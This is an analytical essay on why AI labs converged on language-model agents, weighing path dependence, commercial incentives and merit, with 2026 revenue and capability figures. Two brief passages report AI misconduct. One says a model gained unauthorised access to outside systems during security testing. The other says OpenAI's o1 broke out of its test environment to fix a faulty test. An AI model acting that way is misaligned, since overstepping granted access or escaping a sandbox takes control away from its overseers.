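Text had an advantage before any lab chose an approach, because people had already put huge amounts of it online. The first-person video that would suit world models is scarce. Transformer reports that start-ups pay people to strap cameras to their foreheads and film themselves cooking and doing laundry. At least for developers, the ready supply of text is a real merit of language models, and path dependence did not create it.

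The resources labs have built on top of the text are more path-dependent than the text itself. Developers use existing language models to rewrite training documents, produce demonstrations and judge answers. Each generation therefore makes the next one cheaper to train, but gives less help to developers of very different systems.

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, can have a similar effect. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that some algorithms look superior because of the tests a field happens to use, and that researchers then mistake fashionable algorithms for better ones. Many agent benchmarks today present a task in writing and check the resulting code or document. A system that learns to control a robot from video cannot attempt them, so its developers have to design a new test and persuade others that the result matters. But the popularity of these benchmarks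 is not arbitrary, because a company that needs a bug fixed cares about what they measure.

### Staff who move between labs

People take their methods with them when they change jobs. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a series of departures from Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati that had raised about $2 billion. Several of those who left returned to OpenAI. Fortune saw the losses as a sign of how hard it is for new general-purpose labs to compete with established ones. Researchers who expect to move between such labs have a reason to learn skills that all the labs use, just as nineteenth-century typists had a reason to learn QWERTY.

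Staff moving between labs cannot explain the whole convergence, though. DeepSeek and Moonshot build the same kind of system as the leading American labs even though, according to Fortune, they do not compete for the same pool of people. They could learn the methods from papers and released models. Departures can also add variety, as when David Silver left Google DeepMind to pursue pure reinforcement learning.

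### Imitation under uncertainty

Labs may also copy each other because they don't know which approach is best and assume that others know something they don't. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this process, which they called an informational cascade, can go wrong even when everybody reasons well.

Suppose that one of two designs, A and B, is better, and that each lab runs a private test that identifies it two times out of three. Each lab can see which design earlier labs chose, but not their test results. The first lab follows its own test. The second does too, because even if its result conflicts with the first lab's choice, the evidence is evenly balanced. If both choose A, the third lab can infer that two tests favoured A, so it chooses A even if its own test favours B. The fourth lab therefore learns nothing new from the third lab's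 choice. It is in the same position as the third and also chooses A, as does every lab after it.

With these numbers, the labs settle on the worse design about one time in five. If a hundred labs pooled their test results, they would almost certainly find the better one. In a cascade, a hundred adoptions can look like a hundred pieces of evidence for a design, even though only the first few adoptions are evidence.

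A cascade rests on beliefs, so one convincing public result can end it. The lock-in in Arthur's model is harder to break, because each lab may know that B would be better for everyone and still have no reason to switch first.

In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, recalls that reasoning models spread from OpenAI to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic within a few months. This looks like a cascade but probably wasn't one, because those labs could see how well OpenAI's o1 performed and didn't have to rely only on the fact that OpenAI had chosen the method. Cascades are more likely when a rival's results are secret. When OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, for example, outsiders could see the decision but not the research behind it.

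### What researchers report

Some well-known researchers have described the pressure to conform from personal experience. Jerry Tworek worked at OpenAI for almost seven years and led its work on reasoning models. When he left in January 2026, he told colleagues he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. In an interview on the Core Memory podcast episode *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger*, Tworek said that high-risk work had become difficult as the company changed.

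The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises Tworek's reasons. The major labs all refine the same transformer technology, and competition forces them to keep showing strong results. Teams have fixed responsibilities, so research across teams is hard to organise. Pay is so high that researchers do not want to risk their jobs on an idea that may fail. The last two reasons would apply even if a lab's leaders wanted more variety.

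Llion Jones, a co-inventor of the transformer and now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, has made a similar point about pay. In a talk quoted by VentureBeat, he asked whether researchers hired on million-dollar salaries feel free to try wild ideas, or feel pressure to prove their worth and "go for the low hanging fruit". Jones has said he is "absolutely sick" of transformers, but in remarks published by MUFG, the Japanese bank, he denied having become "anti-Transformer" and pointed to continuing advances in coding agents.

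Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, said of the AI industry in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" and "everyone started to do the same thing" (subtitled frame reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). In his view, there are now more AI companies than ideas.

These accounts are good evidence that researchers find it hard to pursue unusual ideas inside a large lab, but weaker evidence that the neglected ideas would have worked. All three researchers left large labs and have a stake in the claim that important discoveries lie elsewhere. Researchers whose favourite projects lost a fair competition for resources would also complain of conformity. Records of what the labs turned down, and why, would be more informative, but labs rarely publish them.

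### When path dependence does harm

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the most persistent critics of David and Arthur, found virtually no evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the layout August Dvorak patented in 1932. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost within ten days. *The Dvorak Keyboard*, an online history of the layout, describes those experiments as biased at best and possibly fabricated. According to Puffert, the ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2% to 6%.

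This objection weakens David's conclusion more than the history behind it. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the claim that independent typing schools gave QWERTY its lead. QWERTY may well have become the standard through an accident of timing and still have left typists little worse off.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three claims that people often confuse. In first-degree path dependence, early events determine the outcome but do no harm, as when a country drives on the left and would have done just as well on the right. In second-degree path dependence, a choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known at the time. In third-degree path dependence, people could have recognised a better option and had a feasible way to reach it, but did not take it. Liebowitz and Margolis consider only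 this third kind a market failure, and they doubt that it happens often.

Their main reason is that someone can usually make money by preventing it. In the example with the labs, a company that owned technology B could pay the first R-lab slightly more than 2 to choose B, the second slightly more than 1.2 and the third slightly more than 0.4. Every later lab would then choose B without a subsidy. The company would have spent a little over 3.6 and could recover it by charging later adopters, who would be getting a more valuable technology.

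Liebowitz and Margolis also point to the competition between Betamax and VHS home video recorders. Sony had been selling its Betamax recorder for two years when RCA launched a VHS machine in the United States in 1977. The RCA machine could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Sony's early lead did not protect it from a rival that offered something buyers wanted more.

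David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, rejects this three-way classification, saying it is of little use to historians and misleading for policy. Puffert replies that the interesting cases usually involve imperfect foresight, and that a technology may become locked in before anyone knows what the alternatives are worth. This describes AI research well. But if nobody could have known, the result is only second-degree path dependence by Liebowitz and Margolis's definitions, which means it is regrettable but not due to anyone's failure.

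That argument has a gap when applied to research, because researchers can reduce their ignorance by running experiments. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves discuss a model by the economist Robin Cowan in which nobody initially knows the merits of two technologies. Each trial improves a technology and reveals how good it is. Adopters who consider only their own benefit may stop trying the alternative too soon, whereas a planner who counted the value of the information to everyone else might continue. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this seems to be a third-degree case. Cowan's model is probably the closest match to the AI labs' position, because a lab that runs an expensive test of an unusual design pays for all of it, while its rivals can learn from the result.

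### What would have to be true of language models

For language models to be a case of harmful, third-degree lock-in, four things would have to hold:

1. Some other design would do better than language-model agents if it received similar investment, even after counting the cost of switching.
2. Someone knows this, or could find it out at a cost that the benefits would justify.
3. There is a workable way to make the switch, such as joint funding or a company that can profit from going first.
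4. The labs stay with language models anyway, and they do so because of the lead that early choices created.

Nobody has shown how much world models would improve with more investment. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues (2026) argue that specialised systems use limited resources better than general ones, and they favour world models for planning. Their argument is a reason to run experiments, but they do not measure how much more investment would help.

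Weak results today don't refute the first condition either, since in Arthur's model a technology with few adopters looks weak whatever its potential. The rate of improvement would be more useful evidence. Researchers could train a rival design at several increasing sizes and see whether it gains more from each increase than a language model does on the same tasks. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever questioned whether proving a really different idea requires the largest possible scale. If it doesn't, such experiments are affordable and the second condition could be met. If some designs show their value only at enormous scale, as language models arguably did, finding out whether they work would be expensive.

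The third condition seems to hold for some alternatives. Transformer reports that AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and World Labs, a world-model company founded by Fei-Fei Li, have each raised $1 billion or more. As Liebowitz and Margolis would predict, their investors are paying early costs in the hope of owning a better technology later. Such funding makes permanent lock-in less likely, although it took years to arrive.

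The fourth condition is the hardest to establish because a lab that stays with language models on their merits behaves the same way as one that is locked into them. Astral Codex Ten expects labs to avoid the risk of new paradigms while scaling keeps working and, if it stopped, to spend a few months testing proposals they already had. That would be a weak form of lock-in. But labs could switch that quickly only if someone had already developed those proposals enough to test, and investors have not funded them all equally. Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic reasoning, raised $13.5 million in March 2026, about a hundredth of what Silver raised for reinforcement learning a month later.

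## Commercial incentives to build agents

At first, ChatGPT answered questions and left any action to the user. By 2025, OpenAI and its rivals were giving similar models a command line and letting them work unattended. They had strong commercial reasons to do so, some of which people had been debating since 2012.

### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for building AI tools rather than agents. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the institute, a charity that studied the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, but leaves the driver to decide whether to follow it.

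Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. A tool then explains the result to the user, whereas an agent carries out A. He believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the execution, and so leave the execution out, in nearly all existing software and probably in very advanced AI too. He thought the resulting tools would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than agents.

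Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool might need more data, and that collecting data is a kind of action. He replied that the tool could recommend what to collect, and that programmers could drop particular human checks once experience had shown that the steps worked as intended. Others told him that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He did not rule this out, but he thought that anyone so reckless would also ignore safety theory, and that the remedy was therefore security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

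The independent writer Gwern Branwen replied in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would beat tools both commercially and in ability. The commercial argument uses Amdahl's law, which gives the gain when only part of a process speeds up. If people account for a share *h* of the time, and AI makes the rest *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

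Branwen's example is high-speed share trading. Suppose human approval takes half the time needed to place an order. If the AI becomes four times as fast, the firm places orders 1.6 times as fast, and if the AI becomes 100 times as fast, the firm places them just under twice as fast. A competitor whose AI also handles the approval, with the same speed-up, gets the full factor of 4 or 100. So the faster the AI gets, the more speed a firm gives up by keeping a person in the process.

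People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

The argument about ability is that a system that can act can also choose what to read, which experiment to run and how long to think, so it learns more from the same effort. Branwen adds a proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act. But the proof compares the best possible systems, and a real agent has to learn when acting is a mistake, which Branwen concedes requires enough data. The proof also covers only performance, so it does not address Karnofsky's point about safety.

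### From chatbots to agents

Karnofsky's two steps are still separate in today's agents, since a developer could have the scaffold display the model's command instead of running it. But Branwen better predicted what developers would choose. The technology newsletter Stratechery's *Agents Over Bubbles* (2026) dates the change to December 2025, when Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex began to correctly complete tasks that took hours. It credits much of this to the scaffolds, which let an agent test its code and try again without involving the user. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging its chatbot with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, according to Rijo's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (2026). A user can now start with a question and move on to a long task in the same conversation.

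Companies wanted their software fixed, and developers removed human checks as the models became more reliable, much as Karnofsky had suggested for data collection. None of this required anyone to seize power. The change has brought some of the trouble Karnofsky hoped to avoid. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that its model gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

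The evidence on Branwen's argument about ability is mixed. RL greatly improved DeepSeek's model at mathematics, which supports the idea that systems learn from trying things. But language models still get most of their knowledge from pretraining, which involves no actions, and Branwen's essay itself calls RL a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

Developers may also have less choice about building agents than this debate assumed. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent, whatever its developers intend. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. But it also says that labs are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense.

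### The commercial argument

The business case for agents has five premises:

1. Customers will pay more for finished work than for advice.
2. Each call to a model is worth more when no person has to carry the result to the next step.
3. Coding brings in revenue and also provides training tasks that a program can check.
4. Agents speed up a lab's own research.
5. Agents use enough computing power to fill the data centres that labs have already ordered.

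If all five are true, a lab that sticks to answering questions will fall behind its rivals in both income and research.

### Revenue

The table compares the two largest independent labs. The Anthropic figures come from the company's prospectus, as reported in Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026). The OpenAI figures come from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

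| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | nearly 50% |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion (end of October) | about $50 billion (end of November) |

Annualised revenue is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. Its actual revenue from July to September, scaled up to a full year, is about $68 billion.

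The share of this money that comes from agents is less clear. Business customers provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter, which *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes partly to coding agents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the enterprise business doubled in the quarter (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers*, 2026). If he meant compared with the previous quarter, business customers account for about 75% of OpenAI's growth. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that enterprise spending on OpenAI's agents had already overtaken spending on ChatGPT in April.

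According to the investment site inter.capital, Anthropic's Claude Code had annualised revenue of $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026. Anthropic took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $19 billion, so Claude Code probably brought in about an eighth of the company's revenue. The full share from coding was higher, because this figure leaves out programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools.

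These figures support the first premise, with some reservations. Nearly half of OpenAI's revenue still comes from customers other than businesses. Demand for agents is also much less certain outside coding. Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each employee who uses Anthropic's enterprise plan but does not write code, according to Rijo, though Anthropic says that Cowork gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same stage. Finally, customers pay for usage or a subscription rather than for finished work, so they are billed even when the agent fails.

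### The value of each call

When a programmer copies code out of a chatbot, runs the tests and pastes back the errors, these manual steps limit how much a faster model can speed up the work (Amdahl's law). A coding agent runs the tests itself and calls the model again, so the programmer can do something else or supervise several agents at once. Each call then needs less of the programmer's time, which usually costs far more than the call.

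Agents also protect labs from falling prices. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined more than 21,000 posted prices with benchmark scores to track prices at a given level of model quality. On that basis, the price of a token roughly halved each year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens per task. If the price per token halves and a task takes twice as many tokens, the lab earns as much from the task as before. Customers accept this only if the task is worth the money to them, which is easier to show for a repaired program than for an answered question.

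Stratechery argues that agents also let labs charge more. Chat models had become so alike that customers could easily switch, but an agent works best when its developer designs the model and the scaffold together. Stratechery's main example is Microsoft, which had promoted the idea of interchangeable models and then tied its own Copilot Cowork to Anthropic's technology. This is a plausible reason for labs to prefer agents, though Moonshot's tests of its K3 model in Claude Code and Codex suggest that customers can still mix models and scaffolds to some extent.

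### Coding and the labs' own research

Coding is an unusually good market for a lab because the tests that show customers a bug fix works can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Improving a model on these tests also improves the product the lab already sells. Few other kinds of office work have a similar test. For example, no program can run a marketing plan and report within a minute whether it succeeded.

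The labs also use their own agents. Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as a business plan centered on "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI. By his account, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. OpenAI's internal spending on coding agents is also rising fast, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI.

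This incentive would exist even if nobody outside the labs bought an agent. Its strength is hard to judge because writing code is only part of research. An agent may write nine tenths of the code while people still choose the experiments and interpret the results. A prospectus is also meant to attract investors, who would like to hear that progress will speed up.

### Paying for the data centres

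Anthropic has agreed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, well above its current annualised revenue. The company therefore needs a product whose sales can keep growing quickly.

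Agents can use a lot of computing power. Stratechery points out that one task may require many calls to a reasoning model, and that the tools an agent uses need computing power too. Since one person can direct several agents, demand can grow without many new users. Quilici and colleagues report that long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic on the chips that serve AI models to customers.

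The supply is growing quickly too. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Li's measure grows faster because it also includes memory and communication between chips, which matter a lot when a model answers requests. It measures how many agents the chips could run, not how many customers want.

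Part of the apparent demand is also circular. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest comes back to them as cloud revenue. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment.

The need to fill data centres explains why labs keep building agents better than it explains why they started. Labs could justify ordering this much capacity only if they already expected a product that would use it. The signed contracts now give them another reason to stay with that product, besides the chips and skills that already make language models cheaper to develop.

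### Does money make the labs alike?

All five premises are reasons to build agents, but none specifically requires a language model. A company that wants its software fixed would buy a planner based on a world model if it did the work better or more cheaply. Commercial pressure therefore favours language models only because they are currently the quickest way to a saleable agent. That pressure is a more lasting obstacle for systems that never act, such as Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, because a person would still have to take every action however good the systems became.

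Investors are also willing to wait for sales. They funded AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence before either had a product. Each raised about $1 billion, which is enough to test an idea seriously but far less than the $141 billion that Anthropic has raised, by Mowshowitz's count. So private capital supports some variety among start-ups, but nearly all frontier spending still goes to language-model agents.

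A stock-market listing could increase the pressure for quick results. In its amended prospectus of November 2026, Anthropic proposed to sell shares worth up to $64 billion and warned that growth would slow, possibly sharply. Shareholders may then have little patience for research that does not lead to a product. However, Nolan reports that a special class of shares concentrates power among the seven co-founders, who could protect such research if they wanted to.

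Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, which could reduce the variety of research. When money is scarce, a lab has reason to cut its most speculative projects first and move staff to products that sell. OpenAI may already face this choice, because its annualised revenue did not grow in October or November and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Start-ups without revenue are more exposed because they depend on investors for funding.

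But a fall could also lead investors to look for something different. In June, LeCun warned that AI labs faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). He had an interest in saying so, because he was promoting AMI Labs as the alternative. If the labs cut back, they would also free up chips and researchers that smaller companies cannot afford today.

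The narrowing effect will probably come first, because the labs have to pay their computing bills whatever their shares are worth, and agents are the product they have to sell to do it. Start-ups that raised $1 billion this year can keep working for some time without new money, so the effect on them will become clearer when they next need to raise funds.

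## The case that language models won on merit

Labs may build language-model agents simply because nothing else works as well. Proponents of this view point out that labs first spent heavily on other approaches, which succeeded only in particular games and tasks. Pretraining on human text then supplied the general knowledge those systems lacked. Performance rose so predictably with scale that labs could justify ever larger training runs, and the gains have continued through 2026. If this is right, a lab with no past investments, no customers and no competitors to copy would have chosen much the same design.

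### What human data added

OpenAI gave reinforcement learning a serious trial. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that training OpenAI Five took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion calculations a second, sustained for a day. Training GPT-3 a year later took about 3,640, nearly five times as much. But GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code, while OpenAI Five could only play one video game with some of its characters.

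Pretraining helps because an agent that starts with random parameters must find a reward by luck before it can learn from one. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and only one of 20 possible actions works at each step. An agent choosing at random succeeds about once in ten trillion attempts. A pretrained model that picks the right action 80% of the time succeeds in about 11% of attempts, so a batch of 16 attempts will usually contain at least one success for RL to reinforce.

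Vinyals and colleagues (2019) first trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, to imitate recorded human games. That training alone put it above 84% of human players. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on OpenAI's Universe, told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the project had come too early, because its agents lacked the knowledge that a language model gets from pretraining.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts how well a larger run will go. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and arrived at

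L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens and *L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training data became, because text is not perfectly predictable.

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the second term is 406.4 / 1,148 = 0.35 and the third is 410.7 / 766 = 0.54, so the loss is 2.58. Computation is proportional to *N* times *D*, and each row of the table takes 100 times as much computation as the row above. The last column converts the loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token (the geometric mean, e^−L).

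| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 7.6% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 11.8% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 | 14.8% |

Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) later found that the published constants fitted the original data poorly, but their corrected constants change these losses by only about 0.05.

The second hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only half as much as the first. Labs paid for it anyway, partly because they could estimate the result from small, cheap runs before committing to an expensive one. But the formula does not predict which tasks a model will be able to do, and a small drop in loss can come with a large gain in usefulness.

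Predictable scaling also occurs outside language models. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on the board game Hex and could predict results on larger boards from experiments on smaller ones that used less compute. Scaling laws therefore explain why spending on language models looked like a safe investment, but they don't show that other designs would have scaled worse.

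### The Bitter Lesson

Both camps cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Chess and Go researchers spent years encoding what experts knew, but programs based on search and learning beat theirs. Sutton thinks search and learning can keep improving as computing power grows.

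Supporters of language models think their success fits Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson". Linguists and programmers had tried to write down the rules of language, and a fairly simple network trained on far more text did better. Critics reply that a language model gets most of its knowledge from people, and that the supply of human text will run out. They think AlphaZero, which learned without human games, fits the essay better. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton sided with the critics and said he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

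The essay mainly argues against researchers building in knowledge by hand, and pretraining doesn't quite do that. No one at OpenAI had to decide what GPT-3 should know about chemistry. As labs put more computation into RL, their systems also come closer to what Sutton recommends, even though they still start from human text.

### The results of 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should have a 50% chance of completing. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

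METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) extended METR's analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so models crossed that range easily. The gains since March 2025 lie beyond that range, where longer tasks are harder for AI.

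Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. The frontier gained 20 points in the first 14 months and 24 in the next 15, with no sign of a slowdown.

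The most surprising results came from mathematics. In October OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Lean proof has 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved in the past six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

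Language models produced all of these results, but in different ways. METR tests each model inside a scaffold, sometimes Claude Code or Codex, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Epoch's index scores models on many kinds of test, so it measures agents less directly. OpenAI said that a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of its October results, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an expert mathematician as well as the model. That proof and many of OpenAI's also depended on Lean, a symbolic program, to confirm that they were correct, so supporters of neurosymbolic AI can fairly claim some credit.

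In mathematics, one lab also tried two designs on nearly the same test, which is rare. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind combined AlphaProof, which joined a language model to AlphaZero's learning method, with the neurosymbolic AlphaGeometry 2. People translated the problems into formal language, and the systems solved four of the six, taking up to three days on one. A year later, a version of DeepMind's language model Gemini solved five of six in ordinary English within the contest's time limit, even though DeepMind had good reason to want its older approach to win. The comparison is loose, because Gemini benefited from another year's progress and probably used a very different amount of computation.

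### How much the results prove

The 2026 results are strong evidence that language models are still improving. But they compare language models with people or earlier language models, and almost never with a rival design that had similar resources. OpenAI Five, one of the most expensive rivals of its time, used about a fifth as much computation as GPT-3, and the funding gap has since become enormous.

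Defenders of the merit view can answer that language models attracted funding because they had already produced results. Language was a side project at OpenAI when GPT-2 appeared, and OpenAI moved resources to it from games and robotics because it worked better. This is a good reply for the period before 2020. It is weaker today because a new design has to outdo products that bring in tens of billions of dollars a year, instead of research projects like the ones GPT-2 competed with.

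Language models now also help improve themselves. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. METR saw no strong diminishing returns. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If the finding is right, it supports both explanations. Helping with research is a merit, but a design that speeds up its own development also gains from being ahead, much like the technologies in Arthur's model.

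Another objection is that the tests suit language models. METR's older tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where labs can use automatic checks for RL, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

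Language models also do poorly on tests of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These limits are serious, but they don't favour any rival approach, because nobody has shown that a world model or an agent trained from scratch would design better evaluations.

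### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for a report published in March 2025. 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

Critics of the labs have often cited this figure, but it is much weaker evidence after 2026 because experts have recently underestimated what language models would do. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams also reports that a group of expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the famous Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of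 the year.

The 76% may still turn out to be right. Their opinion was about general intelligence, not mathematics, and many of them would have expected the poor results on judgment. It is also unclear what "current approaches" covers. A respondent who thought only of larger pretraining runs could say that the later growth of RL supplied what they believed was missing. The survey therefore shows what researchers believed before the recent results, and it would need repeating to show much about what they believe now.

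### Would someone have found a better approach?

People who believe that language models won on merit sometimes argue that if a much better approach existed, someone would have found it by now. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects a brain-like design to overtake language models, concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could earn huge profits. But he gives exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat (which became popular only in 2025) and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

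Suitcases and baseball bats show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but far fewer people were looking for those ideas than are now looking for better AI. Byrnes's example of the Riemann hypothesis is a closer comparison. He pointed out that it remained unproved despite a $1 million prize and the promise of lasting fame, and that its proof might still turn out to be simple. Alpöge and Claude have since proved it. Byrnes was right that a proof could go unfound for 167 years, but theirs has 17 million lines and is not the neat insight he had in mind, though a shorter proof may still turn up.

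Byrnes's best evidence is the human brain. It learns from far less data than a language model and uses very little power, so a learning method with those advantages must exist. The brain's example doesn't show that anyone can work out how that method operates, or that it would run well on today's chips.

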